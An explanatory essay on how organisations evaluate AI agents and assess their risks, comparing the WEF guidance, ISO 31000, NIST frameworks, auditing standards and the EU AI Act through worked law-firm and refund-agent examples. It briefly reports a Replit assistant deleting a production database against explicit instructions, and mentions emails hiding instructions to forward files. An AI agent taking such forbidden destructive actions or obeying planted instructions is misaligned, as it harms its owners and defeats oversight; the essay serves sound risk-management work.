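# Evaluation and Risk Assessment of AI Agents: Whether Mitigations Work and Whether They Are Needed

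## What evaluation asks and what risk assessment asks

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and acting on other systems. It might read files, send messages or make purchases. An organisation that wants to use one needs to know how well it works and what harm it could do. Evaluation means measuring how the agent performs and behaves. Risk assessment means identifying the possible harms, estimating how likely and severe they are, and judging which need countermeasures. The two depend on each other, and people often treat them as one activity.

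Before a law firm switches on an AI agent to handle email and calendars, the partners need a risk assessment to decide whether risks such as sending a confidential draft to the opposing side need mitigation. If they then require a person to approve every outgoing message, they need an evaluation to find out whether that rule works. The risk assessment also relies on evaluation, because nobody can tell how often the agent picks the wrong recipient without having watched it choose recipients.

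A mitigation, often called a control or a safeguard, is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. The approval rule lowers likelihood, while stripping attachments from outgoing mail would lower severity. Inherent risk is the risk without mitigations, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. As a hypothetical example, if the assistant sent 2,000 client documents a month and one in 1,000 went to the wrong recipient, there would be two misdirected documents a month without the approval rule. If approvers caught three in four, there would still be one every two months. Testing the assistant can't determine whether that rate is acceptable, because the answer depends on the firm's clients and its duties to them.

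### The four pillars

*AI Agents in Action*, a November 2025 white paper by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, sets out the distinction between evaluation and risk assessment for organisations that are about to adopt agents. It offers practitioners' guidance based on working group meetings, workshops and interviews, not on a trial of whether firms that follow it suffer less harm. The guidance has four pillars: classification, evaluation, risk assessment and governance.

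Classification means describing the agent and its setting along seven dimensions: function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Autonomy and authority matter most in what follows, and they are easy to confuse. Autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself when and how to act. Authority is what it has permission to do, from reading a database to full administrative control. (The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a later playbook under the same title, adds that authority can include making binding commitments for the organisation.) The Forum rates a robot vacuum cleaner as medium in autonomy and low in authority, because it navigates the house by itself but can only sense, move and vacuum. A payroll script has more authority than autonomy, because it moves a great deal of money but makes no decisions.

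The Forum treats both as design choices. As a mitigation, the law firm can let the assistant draft messages but not send them, which lowers the firm's risk without making the assistant any better at its job.

The Forum defines evaluation as measuring an agent's performance and operation in representative contexts. It should produce evidence of how well the agent does its job, under what conditions and with what limitations. The suggested metrics include task success rate, completion time, error types, throughput, robustness to unusual cases, indicators of user trust, and the success rate of tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other programs such as a calendar. Public benchmarks cover part of this, such as SWE-bench, which scores agents on resolving real issues in open-source software. But the Forum warns that such benchmarks mostly have predefined tasks and static environments.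 In a law firm's inbox, the tasks aren't defined in advance and the contents keep changing.

A success rate needs careful interpretation when an agent acts repeatedly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at 70% of flight rebookings. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or 34.3%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, which may well not be true of real requests. The 97% matters to someone who can discard failed attempts, while a firm whose agent acts unattended should care about the 34.3%. Neither figure measures how serious a failed rebooking is, so agents with the same score can pose very different levels of risk.

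The Forum describes risk assessment as identifying, analysing and prioritising the ways an agent could fail or be misused, then determining whether it can operate within acceptable bounds. Benjamin Larsen writes in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* that evaluation supplies evidence, and risk assessment determines what the evidence means for safety and suitability. Governance, the remaining pillar, uses all this to set safeguards and assign responsibilities in proportion to the agent's profile. It overlaps with risk assessment, because the Forum also includes managing risks in the risk assessment life cycle.

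### The five steps of the life cycle

That life cycle has five steps, each with its own outputs. The right-hand column continues the invented law firm.

| Step | What the organisation does | Outputs | The law firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define context | Sets the scope, the intended use and the criteria for accepting risk | Context definition, risk management plan, risk evaluation criteria | Outgoing client mail; at most one misdirected document a year |
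| Identify risks | Looks for possible failures and misuse, their causes and the people they would affect | Risk register | Wrong recipients; hostile emails with hidden instructions to forward files |
| Analyse risks | Estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk, noting existing controls | Scores for likelihood and impact, with the rationale | Two misdirected documents a month, with serious harm to clients |
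| Evaluate risks | Compares the estimates with the criteria | Risk ranking, decisions on acceptance | Far over the limit |
| Manage risks | Avoids, mitigates, transfers or accepts each risk, and keeps monitoring | Control actions, implementation plan, residual risk profile, assessment report, evidence logs, monitoring reports | Human approval of outgoing mail, then a new test |

An organisation uses evaluation at two points in this cycle. Before the decision, it uses test results to help estimate likelihood and impact, and takes its confidence in the tests into account when setting thresholds. After the decision, it uses evaluation results as evidence that its controls work.

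Before the firm decides on the approval rule, it tests the assistant alone. Afterwards it has to test the assistant together with the approvers, who may be tired at six in the evening and approve actions without checking them properly. If the firm reruns its original test and again finds one error in 1,000, it learns nothing about the approval rule, because no approver took part.

The Forum wants this later evaluation to show that mitigations are effective and also "met in implementation". A mitigation can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, approvers might catch three errors out of four in a drill while one of the firm's offices never turned the approval step on. In the invented case, even if every office used the step, there would still be one misdirected document every two months, or six a year, against a limit of one. The firm would have to revise its mitigations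 and assess the risk again, perhaps after removing the permission to send.

A test used to estimate likelihood and severity has to be relevant to the risk in question. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, defines an evaluation's informational value as how much it reveals about the risk it is meant to assess. The paper's criteria are realism, sensitivity to meaningful changes in performance, a close tie to the risk scenario, and sound measurement. The evaluation also has to account for where and how people use the system, because risk depends on both. A careful benchmark of how fast the assistant books meetings would have almost no informational value for the risk of misdirected mail.

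### Two loose phrases, and the ISO terms that fix them

The Forum's wording is flawed in two places. In its central sentence, risk assessment determines whether an agent presents risks that need to be "understood, assessed and mitigated". Taken literally, this is circular, because an organisation would have to carry out an assessment to find out whether it needed one. Presumably the Forum means that a first look shows which risks need a closer one.

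The other confusion causes more trouble because it comes from the names of the steps. In the "Evaluate risks" step, people compare an existing risk estimate with a limit they have already set, without running the agent. The white paper also uses "evaluation" to mean testing the agent, so a manager who hears that "the evaluation is done" could reasonably believe that someone has tested the system when people have only compared the estimate with the limit.

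Older vocabulary from general risk management sorts this out. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guideline that practitioners call ISO 31000, comes from the International Organization for Standardization and covers any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO confirmed it in 2023, and ISO now has a third edition at the committee-draft stage. Under the 2018 text, risk assessment consists of these activities:

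- Risk identification is finding, recognising and describing risks.
- Risk analysis is working out the nature of a risk and, where appropriate, its level, which combines consequences and likelihood.
- Risk evaluation is comparing the results of the analysis with the risk criteria, to determine where the organisation needs to do more.

The Forum's "evaluate risks" is what ISO calls risk evaluation, and using the full term "risk evaluation" prevents most of the confusion. The Forum's life cycle is also wider than what ISO calls risk assessment. For ISO, setting the context and criteria comes before assessment, and risk treatment (choosing and implementing a response) comes after it.

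Risk evaluation supports a decision, and the first option on ISO's list is to do nothing further. An assessment can therefore properly end with the finding that a risk needs no new mitigation. The organisation can also consider treatments, keep its existing controls, reconsider its objectives or analyse the risk further. This last option gives the Forum's circular sentence a sensible reading.

Organisations check whether a mitigation works during risk treatment, which ISO describes as a loop. They select and implement a treatment, assess its effectiveness, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treat it further if not. Besides adding safeguards, treatment can mean dropping the activity, sharing the risk through insurance or a contract, or knowingly retaining it.

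*Risk Management* (2022), the Bureau of Indian Standards' word-for-word adoption of ISO's companion vocabulary, gives more detailed definitions. It accepts "risk mitigation" as a name for treatments that deal with negative consequences. It defines a risk control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. The law firm's approval rule therefore counts as a control from the day the firm adopts it, whether or not it stops anything, which is why the later evaluation is needed. Residual risk is the risk remaining after treatment, and according to another note it can contain risk that nobody has identified, so a residual risk profile that lists only what remains of known risks is incomplete.

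"Inherent risk" has no entry in that vocabulary, and the Forum is vague about it. Inherent and residual risk both combine likelihood and impact, but only the estimate of residual risk takes mitigations into account. The white paper mentions likelihood and impact only for inherent risk, and describes residual risk as reflecting the effectiveness of mitigations.

The law firm must decide where the agent stops and its mitigations start, which is awkward because the developer may have trained the underlying model to refuse suspicious instructions. If the firm treats that training as part of the agent, its estimate of inherent risk will be lower than if it treats the training as a mitigation. Either convention works, but a firm that switches partway through will count the same protection twice.

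El Filali and Bedar draw much the same division from the engineering side. They describe risk assessment as prospective and structural. It maps possible harms with their severity, likelihood and timing, and sets out what the organisation will not accept. They describe evaluation as empirical, testing whether failures occur, how often and under which conditions, and whether a change to the system raises or lowers exposure. They argue that risk assessment stays largely symbolic unless evaluation accompanies it, and that evaluators need a view of the risks to have a standard for judging results.

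That seems right, though their contrast is a little oversimplified. Risk analysts also use historical data, and a pre-launch test is useful only as a forecast. They also describe evaluation as enforcing expectations, but it does so only if someone is able and willing to hold back a launch because of the results.

### Provider and adopter

The Forum distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system, platform or tool, from the adopter, which procures and uses the system. The law firm, which did not build its assistant, is an adopter. The provider and the adopter each hold evidence that the other lacks.

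The provider knows which model the agent runs on, which tools it can call, and how it did in testing. The Forum wants providers to first screen the agent for baseline technical abilities such as planning and tool use, then test it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment. It then wants a closely monitored deployment, with full deployment only after the agent has proved reliable. A provider can learn a good deal from these steps about how often the agent fails, but not how much a failure would harm the particular firm adopting it. The adopter knows which matters are confidential, who the agent corresponds with, and whether its approvers have time to read what they approve.

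The provider can better estimate general failure rates, and the adopter can better judge severity and see whether mitigations are in use. The Forum regards the deployment environment as the most accurate ground truth, but acknowledges that adopters often lack the resources to design thorough benchmarks for it. Larsen concludes that providers and adopters often need to run evaluations together.

Adopters may have little safety information about the agents they use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public material and correspondence with the developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. They invited the companies to correct the entries, and four companies gave substantive comments.

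Those counts measure only what providers disclose. A provider may have run tests that it never published or that it shares only with customers under contract. Staufer and colleagues also left out features of the underlying models, which developers often document separately. Still, a law firm choosing among these products from public documents would usually have no figure from the provider for the likelihood column. It could ask for one before signing, or run its own trial with the assistant limited to writing drafts.

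## Why a performance score does not decide which risks need control

Suppose a provider reports a 98% success rate for an agent. That rate only describes how the agent behaved on a particular set of tasks under particular conditions, so it is not enough to conclude that the agent can run without safeguards. Whether the other 2% call for a mitigation depends on how many tasks the agent handles, what it has permission to do, how bad its failures are, who suffers from them, and how much harm is acceptable.

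### A refund agent with two payment limits

A hypothetical retailer's AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month with a 98% success rate, so it makes 200 errors. Most of them cost the retailer nothing directly, such as when the agent asks for a receipt the customer has already sent. But 5%, or 10 a month, are wrongful payments to people who are not owed the money. For simplicity, assume that each wrongful payment equals the agent's payment limit and that the retailer never recovers it.

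The expected loss is $500 a month with a limit of $50 and $200,000 a month with a limit of $20,000. The agent has the same score in both cases but more authority in the second.

The expected loss is the number of wrongful payments in an average month multiplied by their size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives this as one of the word's standard meanings: the probability of an unwanted event times some measure of its severity. The average does not show variation between months, and some might bring six wrongful payments and others fifteen.

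The retailer might not even learn about these payments from the test that produced the score, because they make up only 0.1% of requests. If the provider tested the agent on 500 typical requests, it would usually measure the success rate to within about a percentage point, but there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that the test would include no wrongful payment. The provider would need to test about 3,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5%.

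### What the score leaves out

The easiest factor to see is an agent's authority, meaning what it is allowed to do. The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook states that in real deployments, one agent can present "vastly different risks" depending on whether it can send external messages, modify records, export data or trigger financial actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a wrong recommendation can matter more when the agent may act on it than when it only displays it.

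Even failures on the same task can differ in severity. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares a coding agent that makes a minor syntax error with one that deletes an entire Git branch, a separate line of work in a software project. A benchmark that records only final success gives both the same score.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure severity separately. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of which was τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. They ran 26 of its airline tasks, whose answer keys other researchers had verified, five times each. A language model judged the transcripts against four constraints, such as verifying the customer's identity and getting transaction amounts right. Incorrect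 charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. High-severity violations were rare, and the newest models violated the constraints much less often than older ones.

From these judgements, Rabanser and colleagues calculated a safety score, which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. They kept it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. The safety score improves on a plain success rate, but it wouldn't give the retailer the information it needs. They weighted low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low ones. A retailer with a $20,000 limit would presumably want a steeper scale. There are also only 26 tasks, and the judging model can make mistakes.

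Exposure is how often the agent encounters situations where it could do harm. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an untested diagnostic model, which could carry a different risk when doctors use it on many patients than when they use it on one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates the effect of exposure for chatbots. It combines tests of how well models responded to American teenagers in mental health scenarios with estimates of how many teenagers use each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases, but with usage included, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model.

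The difference in burden came from usage. Yu and colleagues estimated about 46,200 relevant conversations a month for the OpenAI model and 2,300 for the Anthropic one, a ratio of 20 to 1. The burden differed by less than that, so the Anthropic model did somewhat worse per conversation. A parent choosing a chatbot and a health official deciding where to act first could therefore both be right to rank the two models differently. These figures are illustrations based on assumed usage, not counts of harmed teenagers.

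It also matters who bears the loss. Hansson (2005) argues in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that two risks with the same expected loss need not be equally acceptable. Most people care whether someone seeking a fortune endangers themselves or somebody else. In the refund example, the retailer bears the $200,000 loss. But suppose that 60 of the 190 other errors wrongly deny customers refunds. The retailer's accounts would show those errors as savings. An assessment that counted only the retailer's losses would miss them, and might even reward an agent for making more of them.

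### Facts and the standard of acceptability

The argument so far rests on factual premises:

1. A score describes how an agent behaved on the test's tasks, under the test's conditions.
2. The harm an agent does in use also depends on its exposure and authority, on the severity of its failures, and on whom they affect.
3. Agents with the same score can differ in all of these.

Evidence could count against any of these premises. If agents with equal scores caused about the same harm wherever people used them, the third premise would be false and a score would be a good guide to risk. The refund example shows why that is unlikely.

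Even with all the facts, though, the retailer would have only an estimated loss of $200,000 a month. To conclude that it should act, it must also decide how much loss is tolerable, which is a value judgement. Its finances and the price of mitigations are relevant to that judgement but do not settle it.

Older industries often state this premise as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets its limit, but they can't determine by testing the aircraft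 whether the limit itself is right.

The value premise is harder to notice when it looks like part of the measurement. A traditional legal test for hiring treats the outcome as unfair if employers select any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Wilson and colleagues point out that this 0.8 threshold comes from legal precedent, and that no empirical evidence currently shows it captures unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. A hiring tool that scores 0.82 passes because of where the threshold was set, and would fail if it were 0.9.

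Values also affect how much testing is enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, a scientist needs high confidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient.

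Suppose the refund agent's provider tests 500 requests and sees no wrongful payments. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a rate as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrongful payments a month. With the $50 limit, the retailer could lose $3,000 a month and might reasonably stop testing, but with the $20,000 limit it could lose $1.2 million a month.

Some philosophers have replied that scientists need only assign probabilities and can let whoever has to act decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Here, the provider can sensibly report a range for the error rate and let the retailer decide what rate is acceptable. But the provider still had to choose how many requests to test and which errors to count separately, and to choose well it needed some idea of the consequences of those errors.

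### Adding a mitigation

Now let the retailer add a mitigation, a program that compares each payment with the returns in its warehouse and blocks any payment without a match. Two quantities determine how much this helps. Coverage is the share of harmful cases that pass through the check at all. Efficacy is the share of harmful cases that the check stops when it is running. Multiplying them gives the share of all harmful cases that the check prevents, and the rest remain:

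residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − coverage × efficacy)

Suppose the check has an efficacy of 99%. If every payment passes through it, the expected loss with the $20,000 limit falls from $200,000 to $2,000 a month. If one sales channel bypasses the check, reducing coverage to 90%, the expected loss is $21,800 a month.

| Payment limit | Mitigation | Wrongful payments a month | Expected monthly loss |
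|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | 10 | $500 |
| $20,000 | None | 10 | $200,000 |
| $20,000 | 99% efficacy, 100% coverage | 0.1 | $2,000 |
| $20,000 | 99% efficacy, 90% coverage | 1.09 | $21,800 |

Full coverage means about one wrongful payment every ten months, while 90% coverage means slightly more than one every month. At 90% coverage, $20,000 of the $21,800 monthly loss comes from payments that never reach the check, and $1,800 comes from payments that the check fails to stop. Perfecting the check would save $1,800 a month, whereas extending it to every payment would save $19,800. A test of the check on its own would give 99% at either level of coverage, because it measures only efficacy.

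The formula depends on assumptions that often fail. Payments that bypass the check must be the same size, on average, as those that pass through it. If the bypassed channel sells furniture and the others sell socks, the retailer should measure coverage by money at risk. The check must also work as well on live payments as it did in the test, and nothing else may change when the retailer installs it. If managers trust the check enough to raise the payment limit, the old inherent risk no longer applies. The formula also leaves out any harm the check itself does. If the check blocks 1% of 8,000 proper refunds a month, 80 customers will not get money the retailer owes them.

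The most serious problem is that the formula treats coverage as a fixed share, which is reasonable for accidents but not for fraud. Honest mistakes happen regardless of which channel has a check, but a fraudster will look for the unchecked channel and send every claim through it. If fraudsters were behind all 10 wrongful payments, coverage of the harmful cases would fall to zero and the expected loss would return to $200,000, even though 90% of ordinary payments still passed through the check. The loss could be even higher, because fraudsters could submit more than 10 claims.

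*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, gives a real example from banking. When banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs across several days or banks. The authorities responded by making the splitting a crime. Similarly, if the retailer required human approval for refunds above $1,000, it should expect repeated claims for $999.

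An adversary can also get past an effective check by trying repeatedly. If a check stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

### Two opposite mistakes

The retailer could mistakenly treat the agent's good score as proof that the agent needs no mitigation. With the $20,000 limit, that mistake would cost it $200,000 a month. Organisations make similar judgements about real agents. Rabanser and colleagues count an AI assistant from the software company Replit among agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. The assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

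A clean safety test can mislead in the same way as a high success rate. In red-teaming, testers search a system for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no problems this way doesn't mean the risks are low, because testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

Specialised safety benchmarks usually do not measure how severe failures are either. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their levels. So a manager who asks for a safety score instead of a performance score will probably receive another percentage that gives little information about how bad the failures are.

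The opposite mistake is to treat a working mitigation as proof that the organisation chose the right risk. Suppose the retailer keeps the $50 limit and installs the payment check anyway. The check stops 99% of wrongful payments and saves $495 a month. If it costs $3,000 a month to run, the check works, but the retailer could have left the problem alone. It also does nothing for the 60 customers who should have received refunds, because it can only block payments.

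*Trustworthy Agentic AI* sorts deployments into tiers by the likely consequences of failure, and warns against carrying safeguards from low-risk uses into high-risk ones. A confirmation button may be enough for an agent that schedules meetings, but its success there is no reason to think it is enough for an agent that helps treat patients.

This mistake is particularly easy to make when developers use the same list of risks to design both the mitigations and the tests. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks as testing for known, predefined risks, and only two as looking for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A developer could improve its results on all 170 and still learn nothing about a harm missing from the list.

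### Does the distinction collapse?

A good objection to this is that people also use evaluations to decide whether mitigations are needed, not only whether they work. For misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, Shah and colleagues use dangerous capability evaluations to assess whether mitigations are necessary, then red teaming to assess whether they are sufficient. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. Red teaming is also a way of testing a system, so on this account evaluation is enough to answer both questions, and risk assessment seems unnecessary.

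The same exercise can test whether mitigations work and whether they are needed. Testers try to misuse the model and see how far they get. If mitigations are in place, the result helps to show whether they are adequate. If none are in place, the result shows whether the model has the dangerous capability, and the developer introduces mitigations only if it does.

The objection succeeds against a crude version of the distinction, in which testing is part of evaluation but not of deciding what needs control. But it doesn't show that a score decides what needs control, because the Google DeepMind approach relies on much more than the score.

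Before evaluating a model's capabilities, analysts do threat modelling, which means working out who might use the model to cause severe harm, how they would do it and what damage would follow. They use this to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer should add mitigations. The evaluation then measures whether the model is approaching a threshold. Shah and colleagues call this process "Capability-based risk assessment". Without a threshold, a developer could not tell from a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks whether to add mitigations.

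Setting the threshold also requires a value judgement. Shah and colleagues discuss a threshold based on whether a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm by helping them build a bioweapon. They acknowledge that designing the test first requires a precise definition of "meaningfully". Experts can estimate how much help a model gives, but how much is too much depends on what society is prepared to risk.

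Ziosi and colleagues have a related worry that developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. These thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible, and often neglect circumstances outside the model, such as how many people are trying to carry out an attack. This weakens the link to a concrete harm, which makes it harder to justify a mitigation or decide how strong it should be.

In one case, a score comes close to deciding whether a risk needs control. If a model cannot do something that a particular attack requires, that attack poses no risk, however many people use the model and whatever permissions it has. Such arguments from inability are a legitimate use of evaluation, but they depend on whether the threat model correctly specifies what the attack requires and whether testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

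They also apply only to harms that require ability. The refund agent makes wrongful payments because it isn't good enough at its job, so a higher score generally means less risk. With misuse, a higher score generally means more risk. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-2 but may be less safe, because it can produce harmful outputs that GPT-2 cannot. Readers therefore need to know how a harm would come about before they can tell whether a high score is good or bad for safety. Shah and colleagues leave harm from an AI system's honest mistakes outside the scope of their paper, so their division of labour fits refund fraud better than refund errors.

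The two assessments therefore differ in the question they answer, and both can use the same test. Suppose the retailer writes 100 fraudulent refund claims and tries them on the agent alone, and 40 succeed. That result, together with the payment limit and an estimate of how often real fraudsters try, helps the retailer decide whether it needs a mitigation. The retailer then installs the check and tries the same claims again, and 2 succeed. The check has stopped 38 of the 40 that would have worked, an efficacy of 95% against those claims. If the retailer had run only the second test, it would have known that 2 of the 100 claims got through, but not whether the check was good or the agent was already hard to fool.

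## How standards and laws separate the two tasks

The retailer in the refund example ran its fraudulent test claims twice, once to help decide whether it needed a payment check and once to find out whether the check worked. US government security specialists and financial auditors have long treated these as separate jobs, and distinguish them more precisely than most of the newer AI rules do. Such rules are good evidence of how institutions organise the work, but weak evidence that organising it this way prevents harm.

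### Two guides for government computers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical guidance for the federal government, covers each task in a separate guide. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) covers how to find out which risks an organisation faces. Assessors identify threats, the weaknesses they could exploit, the harm that would follow and its likelihood. Leaders then choose a response, and a companion NIST bulletin (2012) gives them much the same options as ISO does.

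NIST's guide to testing controls is SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (draft, NIST, 2021; final version, NIST, 2022). Assessors use it to determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". At the retailer, they would find out whether staff have connected the payment check to every sales channel, whether it blocks payments that have no matching return, and whether wrongful payments fall.

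Wrongful payments might not fall even if staff connect the check everywhere and it blocks every unmatched payment. Fraudsters could post boxes of stones, which the warehouse would log as returns. The check would then find a match and allow the payment.

Agencies use both guides within NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a cycle in which an agency categorises a system, selects controls, implements them, assesses them, authorises the system to run and monitors it. Risk assessors help to choose the controls and to decide how often and how rigorously to test them. Control assessors report their findings, and risk assessors treat any failed or missing control as a possible vulnerability.

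The agency needs the risk assessment to prioritise such a finding. An assessor can report that the payment check doesn't cover telephone orders, but the retailer can't tell how urgent that is until someone estimates how much money goes out through telephone orders. An authorising official uses the risk assessment to make the final decision on whether to run the system as it stands or protect it further.

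NIST notes that early in a system's life, nobody may know which controls will exist or whether they will work, so a rough ranking based on only a few factors may be appropriate. The estimate can be far more specific after a control assessment, but NIST also warns that evaluating a control can eventually cost more than the extra information is worth. A retailer with a $50 payment limit and $500 a month at stake could reach that point quickly.

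NIST also cautions in the guide that assessors can miss some risks depending on whether they begin with threats, with the harms they most want to avoid, or with known weaknesses. It suggests checking the result from a second starting point. If the retailer began with fraudsters, it would think of false claims and could easily overlook the 60 customers whose proper refunds the agent refuses. It would be more likely to find those customers if it then started again from the people the agent could harm.

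### How auditors test a control

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because a company can have excellent written controls that nobody follows. *AS 2201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls over financial reporting. It separates design effectiveness from operating effectiveness.

A control is designed effectively if it could prevent or detect the relevant errors and fraud when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if those people actually run it as designed. Suppose the law firm's approvers can see the text of each outgoing message but not the recipient's address. The approval rule is then badly designed for catching misdirected mail, and more diligent approvers would not help. If the approvers can see the address but approve every message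 unread, the rule may be well designed, but it is not operating effectively.

Auditors assess risk first to decide which controls to test. They need not test a control if its failure would present no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, meaning an error in the accounts large enough to matter. They need more evidence for a tested control when it is more likely to be ineffective, or when its failure is more likely to result in a serious weakness.

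The PCAOB also ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff about the control, watching them operate it, inspecting the documents it leaves behind, and independently performing it again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. An adopter of an AI agent could use the same ranking. Asking the provider by email whether its filter is switched on would rank lowest, while sending known harmful requests through the live filter is much closer to performing the control again.

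Auditors also generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. They judge the severity of a deficiency by whether the controls could reasonably fail to stop a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, regardless of whether one has happened. By that standard, the law firm couldn't dismiss a broken approval step just because no client had yet complained.

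The analogy with auditing has limits. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on a person, provided the company's general computer controls work. That is reasonable for a program that applies a fixed rule to every transaction, but less so for a language model, which may judge two similar cases differently. Auditors also look for an agreed harm, a material misstatement, whereas an agent's errors might lose money, expose secrets or deny someone a service.

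### NIST's framework for AI

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) brings the division to AI, though less cleanly. It is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that describes the work, has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, and applies to all the other work.
- Map establishes what the system is for, whom it could affect, how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and the likelihood and size of each impact.
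- Measure covers testing, analysis and monitoring.
- Manage covers the response to the risks.

Map is close to the Forum's risk assessment. By the end of Map, an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. A law firm might decide, before paying for any tests, to reject an agent that files court documents unsupervised. At that stage, the firm would estimate likelihood from expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and outside advice, so its estimates could be badly wrong for a new kind of agent.

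The measure function combines several tasks. Organisations measure the system's performance in conditions similar to those of its intended use, regularly assess whether existing controls are effective, and demonstrate that the residual risk does not exceed their stated tolerance. ISO would call the last task risk evaluation. A manager who hears that the measure function is complete should ask which of these tasks colleagues have done.

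Still, NIST connects the functions well. Organisations choose their measurements from the risks they mapped, starting with the most significant, and document any risks that they will not or cannot measure. This helps prevent them from testing only what existing benchmarks cover. If the retailer has no way to measure wrongly refused refunds, it has to record that, and the missing figure should not be read as zero. NIST also wants independent assessors, or experts who were not the system's front-line developers, to take part regularly.

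NIST expects most organisations to begin with the map function once they have policies in place, but lets them carry out the functions in any order and repeat them. This flexibility is sensible for guidance that has to suit both a bank and a small charity, but it also allows an organisation to test first and then list only the risks its tests covered.

Ziosi and colleagues write that most risk management standards specific to AI were designed for narrow systems. The intended use of a program that reads X-rays is fairly easy to describe, but a general-purpose agent can do many things its adopter never planned. They also write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. NIST is working on more specific guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, to increase their confidence in deploying agents.

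### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a similar process for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management system throughout the product's life. An agent that handles shop refunds would normally fall outside the high-risk class.

The provider identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates and evaluates the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, taking account of what it learns from monitoring after launch. "Evaluate" here means to judge the risk, as in the ISO vocabulary. The provider then adopts measures to address the risks, and must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 covers testing separately.

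Under the Act, testing is also meant to identify the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures, so it helps the provider choose its mitigations. But testing must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include acceptable residual risk, so a provider could hardly show compliance by testing only a version with the mitigations switched off. The same duty to test therefore covers both choosing mitigations and deciding whether the mitigated system complies.

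Providers must define their metrics and probabilistic thresholds before they test. A company that sells hiring software, for example, can't measure a 4% error rate and then set its limit at 5%. But the Act doesn't specify the thresholds, so the provider makes the first value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

The 2024 text of the Act applied Article 9 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for many of them and August 2028 for others. A company working out its duties in December 2026 should therefore use the date in the Act as amended.

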